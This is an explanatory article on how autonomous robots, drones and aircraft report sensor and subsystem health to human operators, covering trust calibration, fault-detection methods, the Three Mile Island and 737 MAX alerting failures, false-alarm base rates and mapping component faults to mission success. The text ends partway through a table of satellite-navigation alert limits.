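# Reporting sensor and subsystem status to the operators of autonomous systems

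## What a status report tells the operator and what it leaves open

Autonomous systems such as drones, ground robots, ships, cars and software agents usually have an operator, a person on board or at a distance who supervises the system and can intervene. Operators seldom see the system's parts, so they depend on status reports, the messages and displays that give the condition of its sensors and subsystems. A subsystem is any part with its own function, such as positioning, propulsion, communications or the software that recognises obstacles. A useful report needs both engineers' work on detecting faults and psychologists' work on how operators interpret reports of them.

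Suppose a remote operator is watching a wheeled robot carry medical supplies along a forest track when the message "lidar degraded" appears in yellow. The robot finds obstacles with lidar, which measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses. The robot is still moving, and the operator has to decide whether to let it go on, slow it down, or stop it and send somebody to fetch it.

She now knows that the lidar is degraded, meaning that it has lost performance but still partly works. She does not know how much range it has lost, whether the loss will grow, whether the cameras can make up for it, or whether anything on the track ahead takes a good lidar to see. Her decision depends on the robot's capability, which is how likely it is, in its present condition, to complete its mission acceptably. The mission is this particular job under the conditions the robot will meet. Israelsen (2017),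 in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, describes an operator in a similar position, who supervises an unmanned ground vehicle that must leave a road network while evading a pursuer. She has no detailed knowledge of how the vehicle works or makes decisions. Israelsen uses "assurance" for any property or behaviour of a system that raises or lowers a user's trust. A status report is an assurance in this sense, and so is a stated probability that a plan will succeed.

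### From the sensor to the decision

Four links connect the lidar to the operator's action: the lidar's true condition, its reported condition, the operator's judgement of what the robot can do, and her decision to leave the robot in control or take over. Any one of these can go wrong while the others are sound.

A sensor's true condition can change after it has been correctly reported. Suppose mud dries on a lidar's window and cuts its range from 40 metres to 15. The mud may fall off at the next bump or thicken at the next puddle, so a report that was right at noon can be wrong ten minutes later.

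A status report can miss a real fault or raise a false alarm. If the diagnostic software checks only that the lidar sends data at the normal rate, a muddy lidar passes the check and the status light stays green. The same software may give a warning about a clean lidar on open ground that reflects few pulses.

A correct status report can still lead an operator to misjudge what a robot can do. She might stop it because of a warning that its sensor range is down to 15 metres, even though that is plenty for the remaining 200 metres of smooth track at walking pace. Or she might send it into heavy rain because every status light is green, although weather can reduce a robot's capability without any component failing. Okamura and Yamada (2020) built an experiment around this kind of change in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*. In it, 116 people inspected roads for potholes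 with a simulated drone, and the reliability of its automatic inspection could vary with the weather.

Preliminary results from small groups suggest that a status message can, for a while, outweigh a record that contradicts it. In *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect*, Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette (2021) ran an online game in which participants decided each round whether to accept a search robot's findings before they saw its score. In one version, the robot scored well every round, but after the third it began sending messages that it would not identify targets accurately. The number of participants who accepted its findings dropped from 23 to 13 after the first message. In the opposite version, the robot lost points every round, apologised and promised to do better, and the number who accepted its findings rose from 10 to 18. Participants started ignoring the messages after about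 two rounds.

Finally, an operator may judge a system correctly but fail to act on that judgement, or act too late. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) points out that operators sometimes trust an automated system and intend to use it, but have no time to engage it or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Lack of time can also prevent an operator from stopping a system, as when our operator decides to stop the robot but the command arrives three seconds after the robot has reached the ditch. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) notes that operators with heavy workloads are likely to rely on an automated assistant even if they do not trust it.

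An operator's action alone is poor evidence about the status report. If she lets a robot with impaired vision drive into a tree, the diagnostics may have missed the fault, she may have misread a correct warning, or she may have understood the warning but been too busy to act. Better fault detection would help only in the first case.

### Trust and its three bases

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve her goals when the situation is uncertain and she is vulnerable. They object to defining trust as an intention or a behaviour, as other writers had, because this confuses trust with other things that affect behaviour, such as workload and the operator's confidence in her own skill. They borrow a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour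 as far as circumstances allow. In this sequence, trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour. A status report informs the operator's beliefs, at the start of the sequence, so other factors can still affect whether she presses the stop button.

What sort of information supports trust? Lee and See give three bases, which go back to earlier work by Lee and Moray.

- Performance is what the automation does, now and in the past: its reliability, predictability and ability.
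- Process is how it does it, that is, whether its algorithms suit the situation and can achieve the operator's goals.
- Purpose is why it exists, and whether the present use falls within what the designer intended.

In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) apply the three categories of performance, process and purpose to an unmanned vehicle. On performance, the operator should know, for example, that the vehicle tends to be unreliable on certain terrain but communicates well with the command center. On process, she should know whether its algorithm only monitors an area or actually identifies threats within some distance. As for purpose, she should understand the vehicle's current purpose, such as detecting threats along a route. This shifts the meaning of "purpose" slightly, from what the designer intended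 to what the vehicle is currently doing, which is easy to miss because both papers use the same word.

"Lidar degraded" is primarily information about performance. It also concerns process, because an obstacle-avoidance algorithm that suits dense range data may not suit sparse data. It concerns purpose, in Lee and See's sense, because if the designer intended the robot to travel on rough tracks with a working lidar, they may never have provided for its use there with a muddy one.

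A list of component conditions does not settle whether the robot can do its job. If a sensor fails, the designer may have included a second one as a backup, or the job may hardly require the failed sensor. A robot whose components all work may still be unsuited to the job, for example because it must ford a stream and was not designed to. Purpose in Lee and See's sense concerns proper use and does not predict success, so the robot can fail even when used as its designer intended. To judge whether the robot can complete its mission, the operator needs to know what the mission demands of a component and what else could meet that demand, and the list includes neither.

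Another reason not to build trust on component lights alone is that trust with only one basis is often fragile, while trust with several can be quite stable, according to the studies that Lee and See review. They recommend giving operators information on all three bases, but add that "the mere availability of information will not ensure appropriate trust", because people also have to be able to take it in.

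### Calibration, overtrust and undertrust

Trust is appropriate when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See call this match calibration. They draw it as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability, with overtrust above the line and "distrust" below it; later writers mostly say undertrust for the latter. Perkins and colleagues, following earlier work by Okamura and Yamada, put the comparison in terms of probability. Let $P_{\text{auto}}$ be the probability that the system will succeed at the task, and $P_{\text{trust}}$ the user's estimate of that probability. Then

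$$\text{overtrust: } P_{\text{trust}} > P_{\text{auto}}, \qquad \text{undertrust: } P_{\text{trust}} < P_{\text{auto}}.$$

If the robot has a 70% chance of delivering the supplies and the operator would put it at 95%, she overtrusts it. At 40% she undertrusts it. This is narrower than Lee and See's attitude, since a number leaves out how exposed the operator feels, but it has the advantage that somebody could in principle check it. (One delivery succeeds or fails and shows little either way, which is part of why calibration is hard to measure.)

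The formula also brings out a limit on what coarse reports can achieve. Suppose, with invented figures, that four out of five "lidar degraded" messages come from a film of dirt, which leaves the robot a 95% chance of completing this mission, and the fifth comes from a failing motor inside the sensor, which leaves it 40%. An operator who knows all this, and has only the message to go on, should estimate

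$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.40 = 0.84.$$

Over many such messages her estimate is right on average, but it is wrong each time, by 11 points too low for the dirty sensor and 44 points too high for the failing one. Lee and See call this problem poor resolution, when a large range of capability maps onto a small range of trust. The operator cannot correct it here by taking more care, because the report gives two very different conditions the same label. Lee and See also ask for specificity, meaning that trust should attach to a particular function and follow capability from moment to moment. Status reports are an obvious way to help trust follow these changes in capability, provided the reports are current.

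Both too much trust in automation and too little do damage. As an example of misplaced trust, Lee and See give the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also cite paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefit of having them. Relying on automation where it is unsuitable is usually called misuse, and rejecting automation that would have done the job is called disuse. Chen and colleagues add a third case, in which the operator rightly overrides faulty automation but then makes the wrong correction. For the robot on the track, a low estimate of capability is therefore not by itself a reason for the operator to take over. She also has to consider whether she can drive it better through a delayed video link.

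People who are more trusting of automation do not necessarily overtrust it. In an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, described by Lee and See, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. Users can also believe their trust is well calibrated when it is not. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (2026) distinguishes perceived from actual calibration and observes that high trust can coexist with poor calibration.

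If a status report reveals that a system is unreliable, and the operator understands it, her trust ought to fall. The aim of the report therefore cannot be to make her trust the system more. Chen and colleagues state that "it is not expected that trust will increase with transparency".

### Where component health sits in the transparency model

The same 2014 report introduced the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, usually shortened to SAT, which sorts the information that an operator might need about an autonomous system. The name comes from Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, comprehends what they mean together, and projects what will happen next. Endsley's levels describe the operator's mind. The levels of SAT describe what the interface should provide:

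- Level 1: the system's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions.
- Level 2: its reasoning, and the constraints and opportunities that it takes into account in planning.
- Level 3: its projection of what will happen, including the likelihood of success or failure and the uncertainty of the projection.

In Endsley's theory, each level builds on the one below. Chen and colleagues do not require levels of transparency to build on each other in this way. They say an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome, without the reasoning.

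A later Army report, *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019), includes the health of a vehicle's components among the several items of current state at Level 1 of this scheme. Its example is a military command display headed "UAV status and health state" (unmanned aerial vehicle). The display has a health bar at the top left and also shows the status of each platoon, progress towards capturing targets, and the planned flight paths as lines on a map. An operator can see that a vehicle is in poor health and where it is going, but has to work out whether it will get there.

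But the same component can appear at the other levels once the display relates it to a plan. Chen and colleagues discuss fuel under Level 2, as a constraint on planning. A grid of blocks represents the tank, each plan takes up some of the blocks, and blocks that would fall below the refuelling line turn red. For Level 3, Cha and colleagues use a battery display that Fuchs and others designed for a swarm of UAVs. A yellow line means that the vehicle can reach its waypoint but lacks the energy to return to the ground station, and a red line means that it cannot reach the waypoint. In their example, the display shows that one UAV has enough charge to reach waypoint 7 and another does not, which is much more useful to an operator than two battery percentages.

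The Autonomous Squad Member, a small simulated ground robot that accompanies infantry, is closer to the robot with the muddy lidar. Its first display had a "current status" panel that marked sensor functionality and fuel as green, yellow or red. A fuller version added the terrain and enemy fire that might hamper the robot, and then a "projected status" panel that used the same colours for resources the robot was likely to lose, made partly transparent where the projection was uncertain. *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) compared the versions and found mixed effects on trust and no effect on situation awareness. Even the projected panel shows only the robot's future resources, not its chance of completing the mission. The battery display can show more because charge converts fairly directly into distance. A lidar's lost range is harder to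 convert because its effect depends on the robot's speed, the track and the other sensors on board.

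## Detecting that a sensor or subsystem has degraded

A robot's diagnostic software has to detect that a lidar has lost range before anyone can work out what the loss means for a mission. Many different faults could cause it. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) sort the faults of cameras, lidars and radars into five classes by origin: hardware (a laser that weakens with age), environmental (mud on the window, fog), calibration (a mounting that vibration has shifted), software inside the sensor, and combinations of these. They count fog as a fault because it corrupts the output, even though nothing in the sensor has broken. That suits an operator, who mainly wants to know whether the robot can see. No single detection method catches all five classes, so engineers usually combine several.

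### Heartbeats and built-in tests

A heartbeat is a short message that a component sends at regular intervals. If several in a row fail to arrive, the monitoring software reports a loss of contact. This method detects crashed software, a cut cable or a lost power supply within seconds and uses almost no resources. In a built-in test, the component checks its own memory, supply voltage or motor speed, usually at start-up and sometimes while running.

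Both methods miss a sensor that runs normally but delivers poor data. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026), a paper on correcting corrupted camera and lidar data, notes that "a sensor need not disappear to fail." A camera and a lidar can both stay connected, synchronised and calibrated while their data degrades, and the software that processes the data still produces output of the expected form.

Checking that a sensor returns some data is a poor way to detect degradation. *AVD* (2026) describes an intelligent wheelchair that relies mainly on lidar to stop in front of obstacles. Its developers placed test objects between about 0.1 and 1 metre away and recorded 2,025 scans in clear air, in water mist, in fine dust and with a thin film over the lidar's opening. Every scan contained some returns from the area ahead. But there were other objects in the background, and the developers claim only that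 nearby returns persisted, not that the lidar detected the test object. A built-in test that looked for returns from ahead would have passed all 2,025 scans, whether or not the lidar had detected the test object.

### Comparing redundant sensors

If several sensors measure the same quantity, software can compare them. Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, work this out for urban air mobility, the planned use of small aircraft for short passenger trips over cities. Their software copilot receives the aircraft's position from GPS, from lidar and from an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which tracks motion by sensing acceleration and rotation. A source counts as reliable if its position lies within a horizontal and a vertical threshold of at least one other source. Write $d^H_{ij}$ and $d^V_{ij}$ for the horizontal and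 vertical distances between the positions from sources $i$ and $j$. The thresholds $H$ and $V$ depend on the aircraft's height above ground, $h$. Then

$$i \text{ is reliable} \iff d^H_{ij} \le H(h) \text{ and } d^V_{ij} \le V(h) \text{ for some } j \ne i.$$

In the main scenario, tall buildings disturb the GPS signal. Suppose, with invented figures, that the horizontal threshold is 15 metres, all three sources agree on height, and the aircraft is really at the 0-metre mark along a street. GPS puts it at 60 metres, lidar at 2 and the IMU at 5. Lidar and the IMU are 3 metres apart, so both count as reliable. GPS is 55 metres from the nearest other reading, so it counts as unreliable. The copilot tells the pilot this and gives the corrected position, but it changes the source in use only if the pilot agrees and another reliable source is available.

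Because agreement is mutual, this rule can never count exactly one source as reliable. Bhattacharyya and colleagues proved this in a formal model of the pilot and copilot. If two sources fail in different directions, the rule rejects all three, including the sound one. This is reasonable, because the three positions do not show which source is sound.

A shared error is more dangerous. Suppose the IMU's position is corrected from the lidar every few seconds, and the lidar matches one building to a similar one further down the street. Lidar then gives 60 metres and the IMU 58, while GPS correctly gives 3. The rule counts lidar and the IMU as reliable and rejects GPS. If the aircraft was using GPS and the pilot accepts the copilot's advice, it switches from a position 3 metres off to one about 60 metres off. The formal proofs do not prevent this, because they cover which sources count as reliable,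 not where the aircraft is. A fourth source would not help if it took its corrections from the same lidar.

The rule can also count two sources as reliable when they disagree by more than 15 metres. With readings of 0, 12 and 24 metres, all three sources count as reliable because the middle reading is within 15 metres of each of the others.

Checking the copilot software against the formal model showed that the software omitted a step in which the copilot confirms that a new source is reliable before recommending a switch. A pilot could therefore have approved a change from one faulty source to another. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also assume in the model that the pilot answers every warning, and they leave late or missing answers to future work.

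A yes-or-no label does not show the pilot how far off the position might be. *Vertiport Navigation Requirements and Multisensor Architecture Considerations for Urban Air Mobility* (2023) describes a navigation design that also uses its estimates and fault monitors to derive "protection levels", which are bounds on the likely position error. The paper warns that it is hard to quantify reliably how far camera-based navigation can be trusted.

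Redundancy can also hide a fault from the operator. Many vehicles fuse their sensor data, combining it into one estimate and giving less weight to data that looks poor. Possenti and colleagues point out that fusion can mask a degraded sensor without identifying the sensor or what is wrong with it. The robot on the forest track might drive well on its cameras all afternoon with a useless lidar, and its operator might see no sign of trouble until dusk, when the cameras no longer have enough light. Software that compensates for a bad sensor therefore needs to report that it is doing so.

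### Comparing a sensor with a prediction

Software can also compare a sensor with what it ought to read. A model of the robot predicts the next measurement, $\hat z_t$, from the last known position and the commands since then. The software subtracts this from the actual measurement, $z_t$, and raises an alarm if the difference, which engineers call the residual, stays large:

$$r_t = z_t - \hat z_t.$$

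Suppose a robot is commanded to drive at 1 metre per second for 10 seconds. The model predicts 10 metres of travel, but the lidar measures 6. The 4-metre residual is far larger than ordinary noise would explain, so something is wrong, but it may not be the lidar. The wheels may be spinning in mud, in which case the lidar measurement is correct and the model's prediction is too high.

This method misses faults that the robot's current activity does not expose. For example, a speed sensor stuck at zero gives the correct reading while the robot is standing still. The method also tends to miss slow drift, because the software usually corrects its predictions with the latest measurements. If a position sensor drifts by a centimetre a second, these corrections make the prediction drift too, so the residual stays small.

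A model can also come from data instead of equations. *LiDAR-based Dynamic Blockage Prediction* (2026) learns separate models of normal and blocked situations from lidar data, then uses them to predict blockages and detect abnormal ones. The designer then doesn't have to specify how everything around a vehicle moves, but the situations in the data limit how good the predictions can be.

### Measuring the quality of the signal

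Some checks measure how much useful information a signal contains. *FIRE-LIVWO* (2026), which combines several sensors to track a robot's position, estimates how much of the scene's light gets through smoke or dust to each pixel of a camera image. It averages these estimates and treats the camera as degraded when the average crosses a threshold.

A second check in *FIRE-LIVWO* tests for directions in which lidar scans leave the robot's position undetermined. A robot can find its position by aligning each new scan with earlier ones, but in a long, smooth tunnel the scans look the same at every point, so they can't show how far along the robot is. No built-in test of the lidar would reveal this problem, because the lidar itself may be working perfectly.

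A sensor can produce a clear signal that is still wrong. If a knock turns a camera two degrees on its mounting, its pictures stay sharp but every obstacle appears slightly out of place. Similarly, strong reflections from nearby surfaces can create "ghost" objects in radar data. Thresholds on signal quality can also flag a working sensor as degraded, for example when a camera faces a pale, blank wall and its image looks much like fog.

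### Learned detectors of blocked sensors

Recent work trains neural networks to recognise blocked or blinded sensors. Cars that rely on cameras to drive need a check like this, and Tesla's cars have a degradation detection system. Dirt can block a camera, but people can also do so deliberately, and *REVIVE* (2026) deals with people who cover a vehicle's cameras with spray paint, stickers or mud.

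In *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025) trained nine networks to grade each pixel of a car camera's image as clear, transparent, semi-transparent or opaque. The best network was 94.0% accurate, compared with 87.4% for an earlier method that graded the image in small tiles, though the two figures come from different amounts of data. A per-pixel map is more useful than a single "camera dirty" light because mud over the lane ahead matters more than mud over the sky.

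The 94% accuracy is partly a measure of agreement with unreliable labels. Beránek and colleagues used WoodScape, a dataset from the car-parts supplier Valeo, of which 5,000 images are public. They found one annotation error that affected 685 images, and inconsistent grades in about 1,375. They produced cleaned training sets but no cleaned test set. They also found that the dataset's makers had spread runs of seven or eight consecutive frames across the training and test images, so earlier networks could be tested on scenes they had trained on. They separated the scenes before running their own tests.

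Real faults are also scarce, so researchers often have to make their own. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) adds simulated dirt, water blur and scratches to an existing set of driving images, and Possenti and colleagues provide 94 routines that inject faults into camera, lidar and radar data at four levels of severity. *VALISENS* (2025) describes a driving system with its own camera monitor. Its developers saw no significant gradual loss of optical quality in cameras put through accelerated ageing, so they produced some faults physically to train the monitor. A detector trained only on artificial faults may miss real ones that look different. *LiDAR-based Dynamic Blockage Prediction* reports a similar problem with earlier learned methods, which need a lot of labelled data and adapt poorly to new situations.

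In *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over*, Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) detect lidar degradation without examples of faults by training on healthy data alone. Their ground robot drives through tunnels with a lidar and radars. From each lidar scan they compute twelve features, including the number of returns, how densely the returns fill the space, how bright they are, and how far the lidar's estimate of the robot's position differs from the radar's. They then train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and tries to rebuild it, on sequences of 100 scans from a tunnel in clear air. The network rebuilds familiar sequences well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error suggests that something has changed. When the error, averaged over the last 50 estimates, exceeds the 99th percentile of errors on healthy data, the robot takes its position from radar instead.

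In one smoke-filled tunnel, the robot switched to radar after 78 seconds, 52 seconds before the lidar data went out of date. This is encouraging, but the evaluation consists of only four runs, and the researchers had no independent record of where the robot was. The method also has two weaknesses. A healthy lidar in an unfamiliar place may produce unfamiliar scans and so cause a false alarm, although this did not happen in the one other tunnel they tried in clear air. The network also calculates a new error only when a new scan arrives, so if the lidar stops sending, the error stays at its last value, which may be a healthy one. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore added a separate rule, essentially a heartbeat check, that treats the lidar as degraded if its latest scan is more than 1.5 seconds old.

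### Measuring the state and not the command

A status light can mislead an operator even when it works as designed. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve in the cooling system of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, opened as expected when the pressure rose but failed to close when the pressure fell. A light in the control room showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the operators relied on the light, believed that the valve had closed, and did not heed other indications that it had not. Coolant escaped through the valve for more than two hours. The operators also cut back the emergency water supply because they feared overfilling the system, and much of the reactor core was uncovered and badly damaged.

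The President's Commission notes that the plant had installed the light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier. Although the light was meant to remedy that problem, it could not show whether the valve was stuck.

The same mistake is easy to make on a robot. If the display shows "gripper closed" as soon as the computer commands the gripper to close, it will show this even when the gripper has jammed. The display should depend on a measurement of the gripper's position or, better, on a force sensor that detects whether the gripper is holding anything. Similarly, "lens cleaned" should depend on a new image, not on the wiper having run.

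After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission called for plants to show the position of these valves in the control room, under an item described in the NRC's *Task II.D: Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements*. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) evaluated acoustic sensors attached to the outside of a valve or its pipe. Flowing steam makes far more noise than the background when the valve is tightly shut, so these sensors can detect the leak itself, which the operators needed to know about. Measurements of a valve's actual state can still be wrong. In a standard on independent checks, the US Department of Energy (DOE, 1993) warns that failures in the sensor, the wiring or the display can make position lights wrong, and that some such failures went undetected for a long time.

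### When the alert itself is missing

The Boeing 737 MAX has two vanes that measure its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. An "AOA disagree" alert was supposed to warn the crew when the vanes' readings differed, which should happen only if one was malfunctioning. The alert mattered because MCAS, a flight-control function that could push the aircraft's nose down without a pilot's command, took its input from a single vane. False readings activated MCAS before two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019.

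The alert did not work on most of the Boeing 737 MAX fleet. The US House Transportation Committee's 2020 report found that Boeing had failed to disclose this, according to Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed "culture of concealment" in 737 MAX design, report says*. Business Jet Traveler gives the committee's figure as about 80% of the fleet, although the alert was certified as a standard feature. AVweb's *Lion Air* reports that Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, which investigated the first crash, also found that Boeing had not enabled the alert correctly.

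When an alert doesn't appear, operators cannot tell whether there is no fault or the alert is not working. The Indonesian investigators linked this problem to the flight before the crash, on which the same aircraft flew with a miscalibrated vane. The crew had no disagree message to record, so the engineer who later worked on the aircraft lacked a clue that would have pointed to the vane. It is less clear how the alert would have affected the crew of the accident flight, who already had several other warnings to deal with.

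A lamp test, in which the pilot presses a button and every warning light comes on, would not have found this problem, because it checks only the lamps, not the logic that turns them on. A better test is to feed the software two different vane readings and confirm that the message appears.

Comparing two sensors can also show that one is wrong, but not which one. Without a third sensor, the safest response to a disagreement may be to stop using both for anything critical. Boeing said in 2019 that a software change would let MCAS turn on only if both vanes agreed.

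### Why most alarms can be false

Even a detector that rarely makes a mistake can produce mostly false alarms if real faults are rare. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that a fault is present in 1 of every 1,000 one-minute windows of operation. The detector catches 95% of faults and gives a false alarm in 1% of healthy windows. In 100,000 windows there are 100 with a fault, of which it catches 95. There are also 99,900 healthy windows, in which it gives 999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

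$$\frac{95}{95 + 999} \approx 8.7\%.$$

The odds are more than ten to one against an alarm being real, but an operator who knew only that the detector was "95% accurate" might think the alarm was almost certainly right. Perfect detection would raise the share of alarms that are real only to about 9.1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.05% would help far more, because it would reduce the number of false alarms from 999 to about 50 and raise that share to about 66%.

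False alarms also become more frequent as a robot has more monitored parts. If 20 independent detectors each give a false alarm in 1% of healthy minutes, at least one of them will give a false alarm in about 18% of healthy minutes. An operator who gets that many may well stop paying attention to them.

A false-alarm rate of 1% is not an unusual starting point. Mukherjee and colleagues set their threshold so that about 1% of healthy training sequences exceed it before they average the errors. Averaging removes brief spikes but can delay a real alarm. Their lidar delivers about five scans a second, so an average over 50 estimates covers roughly 10 seconds. Waiting for two alarms in a row also reduces false alarms but delays real ones. With the invented figures above, about 90% of alarms would then be real if errors in successive windows were independent and each fault lasted through both. Often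 the errors are not independent, because a robot that has stopped on unusual ground will cause the same error every minute.

Laboratory accuracy alone also can't show how many of a detector's alarms will be real, because that depends on the base rate of faults in use. In WoodScape only about 39% of pixels are clear, while a car in ordinary use may have a clean lens nearly all the time. A detector can therefore do very well on the dataset and still produce mostly false alarms on the road. To estimate how many alarms will be real, a designer needs to know the false-alarm rate in healthy operation and how often the fault occurs on the road.

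### Four states worth reporting

Many displays have only two states, "OK" and "fault", so the designer must assign every uncertain case to one of them. At Three Mile Island and on the 737 MAX, the uncertain cases looked like "OK". A status report should distinguish at least four states: working, degraded, failed, and unknown or out of date.

A display should label a sensor or subsystem "working" only if a recent check could have detected the faults that matter and found none. The absence of an alarm is not enough, because the alarm may be broken. A heartbeat shows only that the subsystem is responding, so a display with no other evidence should show "responding" instead.

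A report that a sensor or subsystem is "degraded" should be based on a measured loss of performance and should give the size of that loss where possible. In *VALISENS*, as the camera's condition worsened in two steps, the object-detection software's score fell from 0.65 to 0.54 and then to 0.28, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The first step lowered the score by about a sixth and the second by nearly half of what remained, so showing the same yellow light for both would hide most of the difference.

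To report a component as "failed", the system needs positive evidence that the component can no longer function, such as a failed built-in test or a motor that draws current without turning. A robot's lidar that stops sending data may have failed, but a loose cable would look the same to the operator.

A silent lidar belongs under "unknown or out of date" until a further test establishes its condition. So does any component whose last check has expired, and any pair of sensors that disagree when there is no third to compare them with. Each reading needs a time stamp and an expiry time based on how fast the condition can change, perhaps a second or two for a lidar in smoke and a day for a tyre. At Three Mile Island, the alarm printer fell more than an hour behind events and jammed at one point, so operators who consulted it were reading about plant conditions that had since changed.

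Mukherjee and colleagues combine "degraded" and "unavailable" into a single signal, which suits their purpose because the robot switches to radar in either case. An operator may need to respond to each differently. She might drive a robot blinded by smoke back into clear air, but a robot whose lidar has stopped sending data may need to be restarted or fetched.

If an "unknown" state appears too often, operators may learn to read it as "working". Designers can make it less frequent by running checks more often and adding sensors that settle common disagreements. Showing a green light whenever no fault has been detected would hide the "unknown" states without resolving them.

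## Working out what a degraded component means for the mission

After a robot's software classes a component as working, degraded, failed or unknown, somebody has to work out what that means for the mission. A designer can do most of this in advance by recording which components each mission depends on, so that the system can report what the robot can still do as well as the condition of its components. Another approach ignores the components and measures how well the robot is performing.

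### Mapping components to missions

The designer first lists the functions the mission needs, such as knowing the robot's position to within a metre or seeing cracks in concrete, and then the components each function needs. Reliability engineers often draw these dependencies as a fault tree or a block diagram. During operation, the software combines the condition of each component with these dependencies to estimate the chance of completing the mission.

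When several components support a function, the map has to show whether one alone is enough. Two positioning systems give a drone redundancy if it can fly on either, but not if it needs one for height and the other for horizontal position. The map should also mark causes that can disable several components at once, such as a shared battery, a computer that handles data from two sensors, or dust. It should include operating conditions too, because a working satellite receiver can position a drone over a field but not under a steel bridge.

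### A drone with four healthy components out of five

Suppose a drone has satellite positioning, visual positioning (which uses a camera to track the surfaces around it), a separate inspection camera, lidar and a radio link. Visual positioning is degraded and has a 0.6 probability of working throughout the next flight. Each other component has a 0.99 probability. These figures are invented.

The operator is considering two missions. In an open-field survey, the drone photographs crops and sends the pictures back as it flies. In an under-bridge inspection, it follows a planned route and stores its pictures on board, so it doesn't need the link. The bridge deck blocks satellite signals, and the drone needs lidar to keep clear of the girders.

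| Component | Probability of working | Open-field survey | Under-bridge inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | 0.99 | needs this or visual positioning | no use |
| Visual positioning | 0.60 | needs this or satellite positioning | needed |
| Inspection camera | 0.99 | needed | needed |
| Lidar | 0.99 | not needed | needed |
| Radio link | 0.99 | needed | not needed |

If the components fail independently of each other, the probability that several of them all work is the product of their separate probabilities. The survey loses its positioning only if both forms fail, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004. Therefore

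$$P_{\text{survey}} = (1 - 0.004) \times 0.99 \times 0.99 \approx 0.98,$$

$$P_{\text{bridge}} = 0.6 \times 0.99 \times 0.99 \approx 0.59.$$

A panel of component lights would show the same four green lights and one yellow before either flight. An operator who has flown many surveys with the yellow light on, nearly all of them successful, might well send the drone under a bridge, where it has a 41% chance of failing.

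The number of green lights is also a poor guide because it doesn't show which component is yellow. If the inspection camera had a probability of 0.6 and visual positioning had 0.99, both missions would have about a 59% chance of success.

### When dust affects both cameras

The multiplication above is valid only if the components fail independently. Suppose dust clouds at a site blind both the drone's visual positioning and its inspection camera on 40% of flights. For simplicity, this example ignores any other faults in these two and leaves the lidar at 0.99, although real dust would affect it too. Each camera now works on 60% of flights, and they always work or fail together.

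The under-bridge inspection needs both cameras. The independence assumption gives 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.99, or about 36%, which is too low. Any flight clear enough for one camera is clear enough for the other, so the correct figure is 0.6 × 0.99, or about 59%.

Treating the failures of a main camera and its backup as independent makes the estimate too high if the mission needs only one of them. Suppose the operator wants a rough picture of a pier that either camera could take, and each camera has a 0.4 probability of failing. Assuming independence gives a probability of 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84 that at least one works. The correct figure is 0.60, because the backup fails whenever the main camera does. This error is more dangerous than underestimating, because designers tend to add backups where a failure would do the most harm.

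Even the correct 59% is not much use to an operator who can see the weather, because it averages flights in clear air, which succeed 99% of the time, with flights in dust, which always fail. A report that the drone can inspect the bridge in clear air but not in dust would help her more. If the map marks dust as a shared cause, the software can also lower its estimate for visual positioning as soon as the inspection camera's pictures turn brown.

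### Satellite navigation: a protection level and an alert limit

Unlike the components discussed so far, positioning can rarely be classed as simply working or failed, because that depends on the accuracy the operation needs. An error of three metres would hardly matter over a field but could be disastrous next to a girder.

Aviation has an established method for this. EGNOS is a European service that corrects GPS positions and warns users of faults. The *EGNOS Safety of Life (SoL) Service Definition Document* (2023), published by the European Union's space agency, EUSPA, explains how an aircraft's receiver decides whether it can support a given operation. The receiver cannot know its true error, so it calculates upper bounds on that error, called protection levels. The horizontal protection level (HPL) is the radius of a circle around the true position that is assured to contain the indicated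 position, typically with about a one in 10 million chance of being wrong. The vertical protection level (VPL) does the same for height.

Each operation has a horizontal and, where height matters, a vertical alert limit (HAL and VAL), which are the largest errors that it can tolerate without an alert. The receiver compares the two:

$$\text{available} \iff \text{HPL} < \text{HAL} \text{ and } \text{VPL} < \text{VAL}.$$

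Suppose a receiver calculates an HPL of 25 metres and a VPL of 42 metres. The alert limits in the table below come from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), and the last column applies them to this receiver. ICAO allows vertical limits of 10 to 35 metres for the Category I approach, and the table uses 35 metres, the most lenient.

| Operation | Horizontal limit | Vertical limit | Time to alert | Available? |
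|---|---|---|---|---|
| En-route and terminal flight | 1,850 m | none | 15 s | yes |
| Approach without vertical guidance | 556 m | none | 10 s | yes |
| Approach with vertical guidance (APV-I) | 40 m | 50 m | 10 s | yes |
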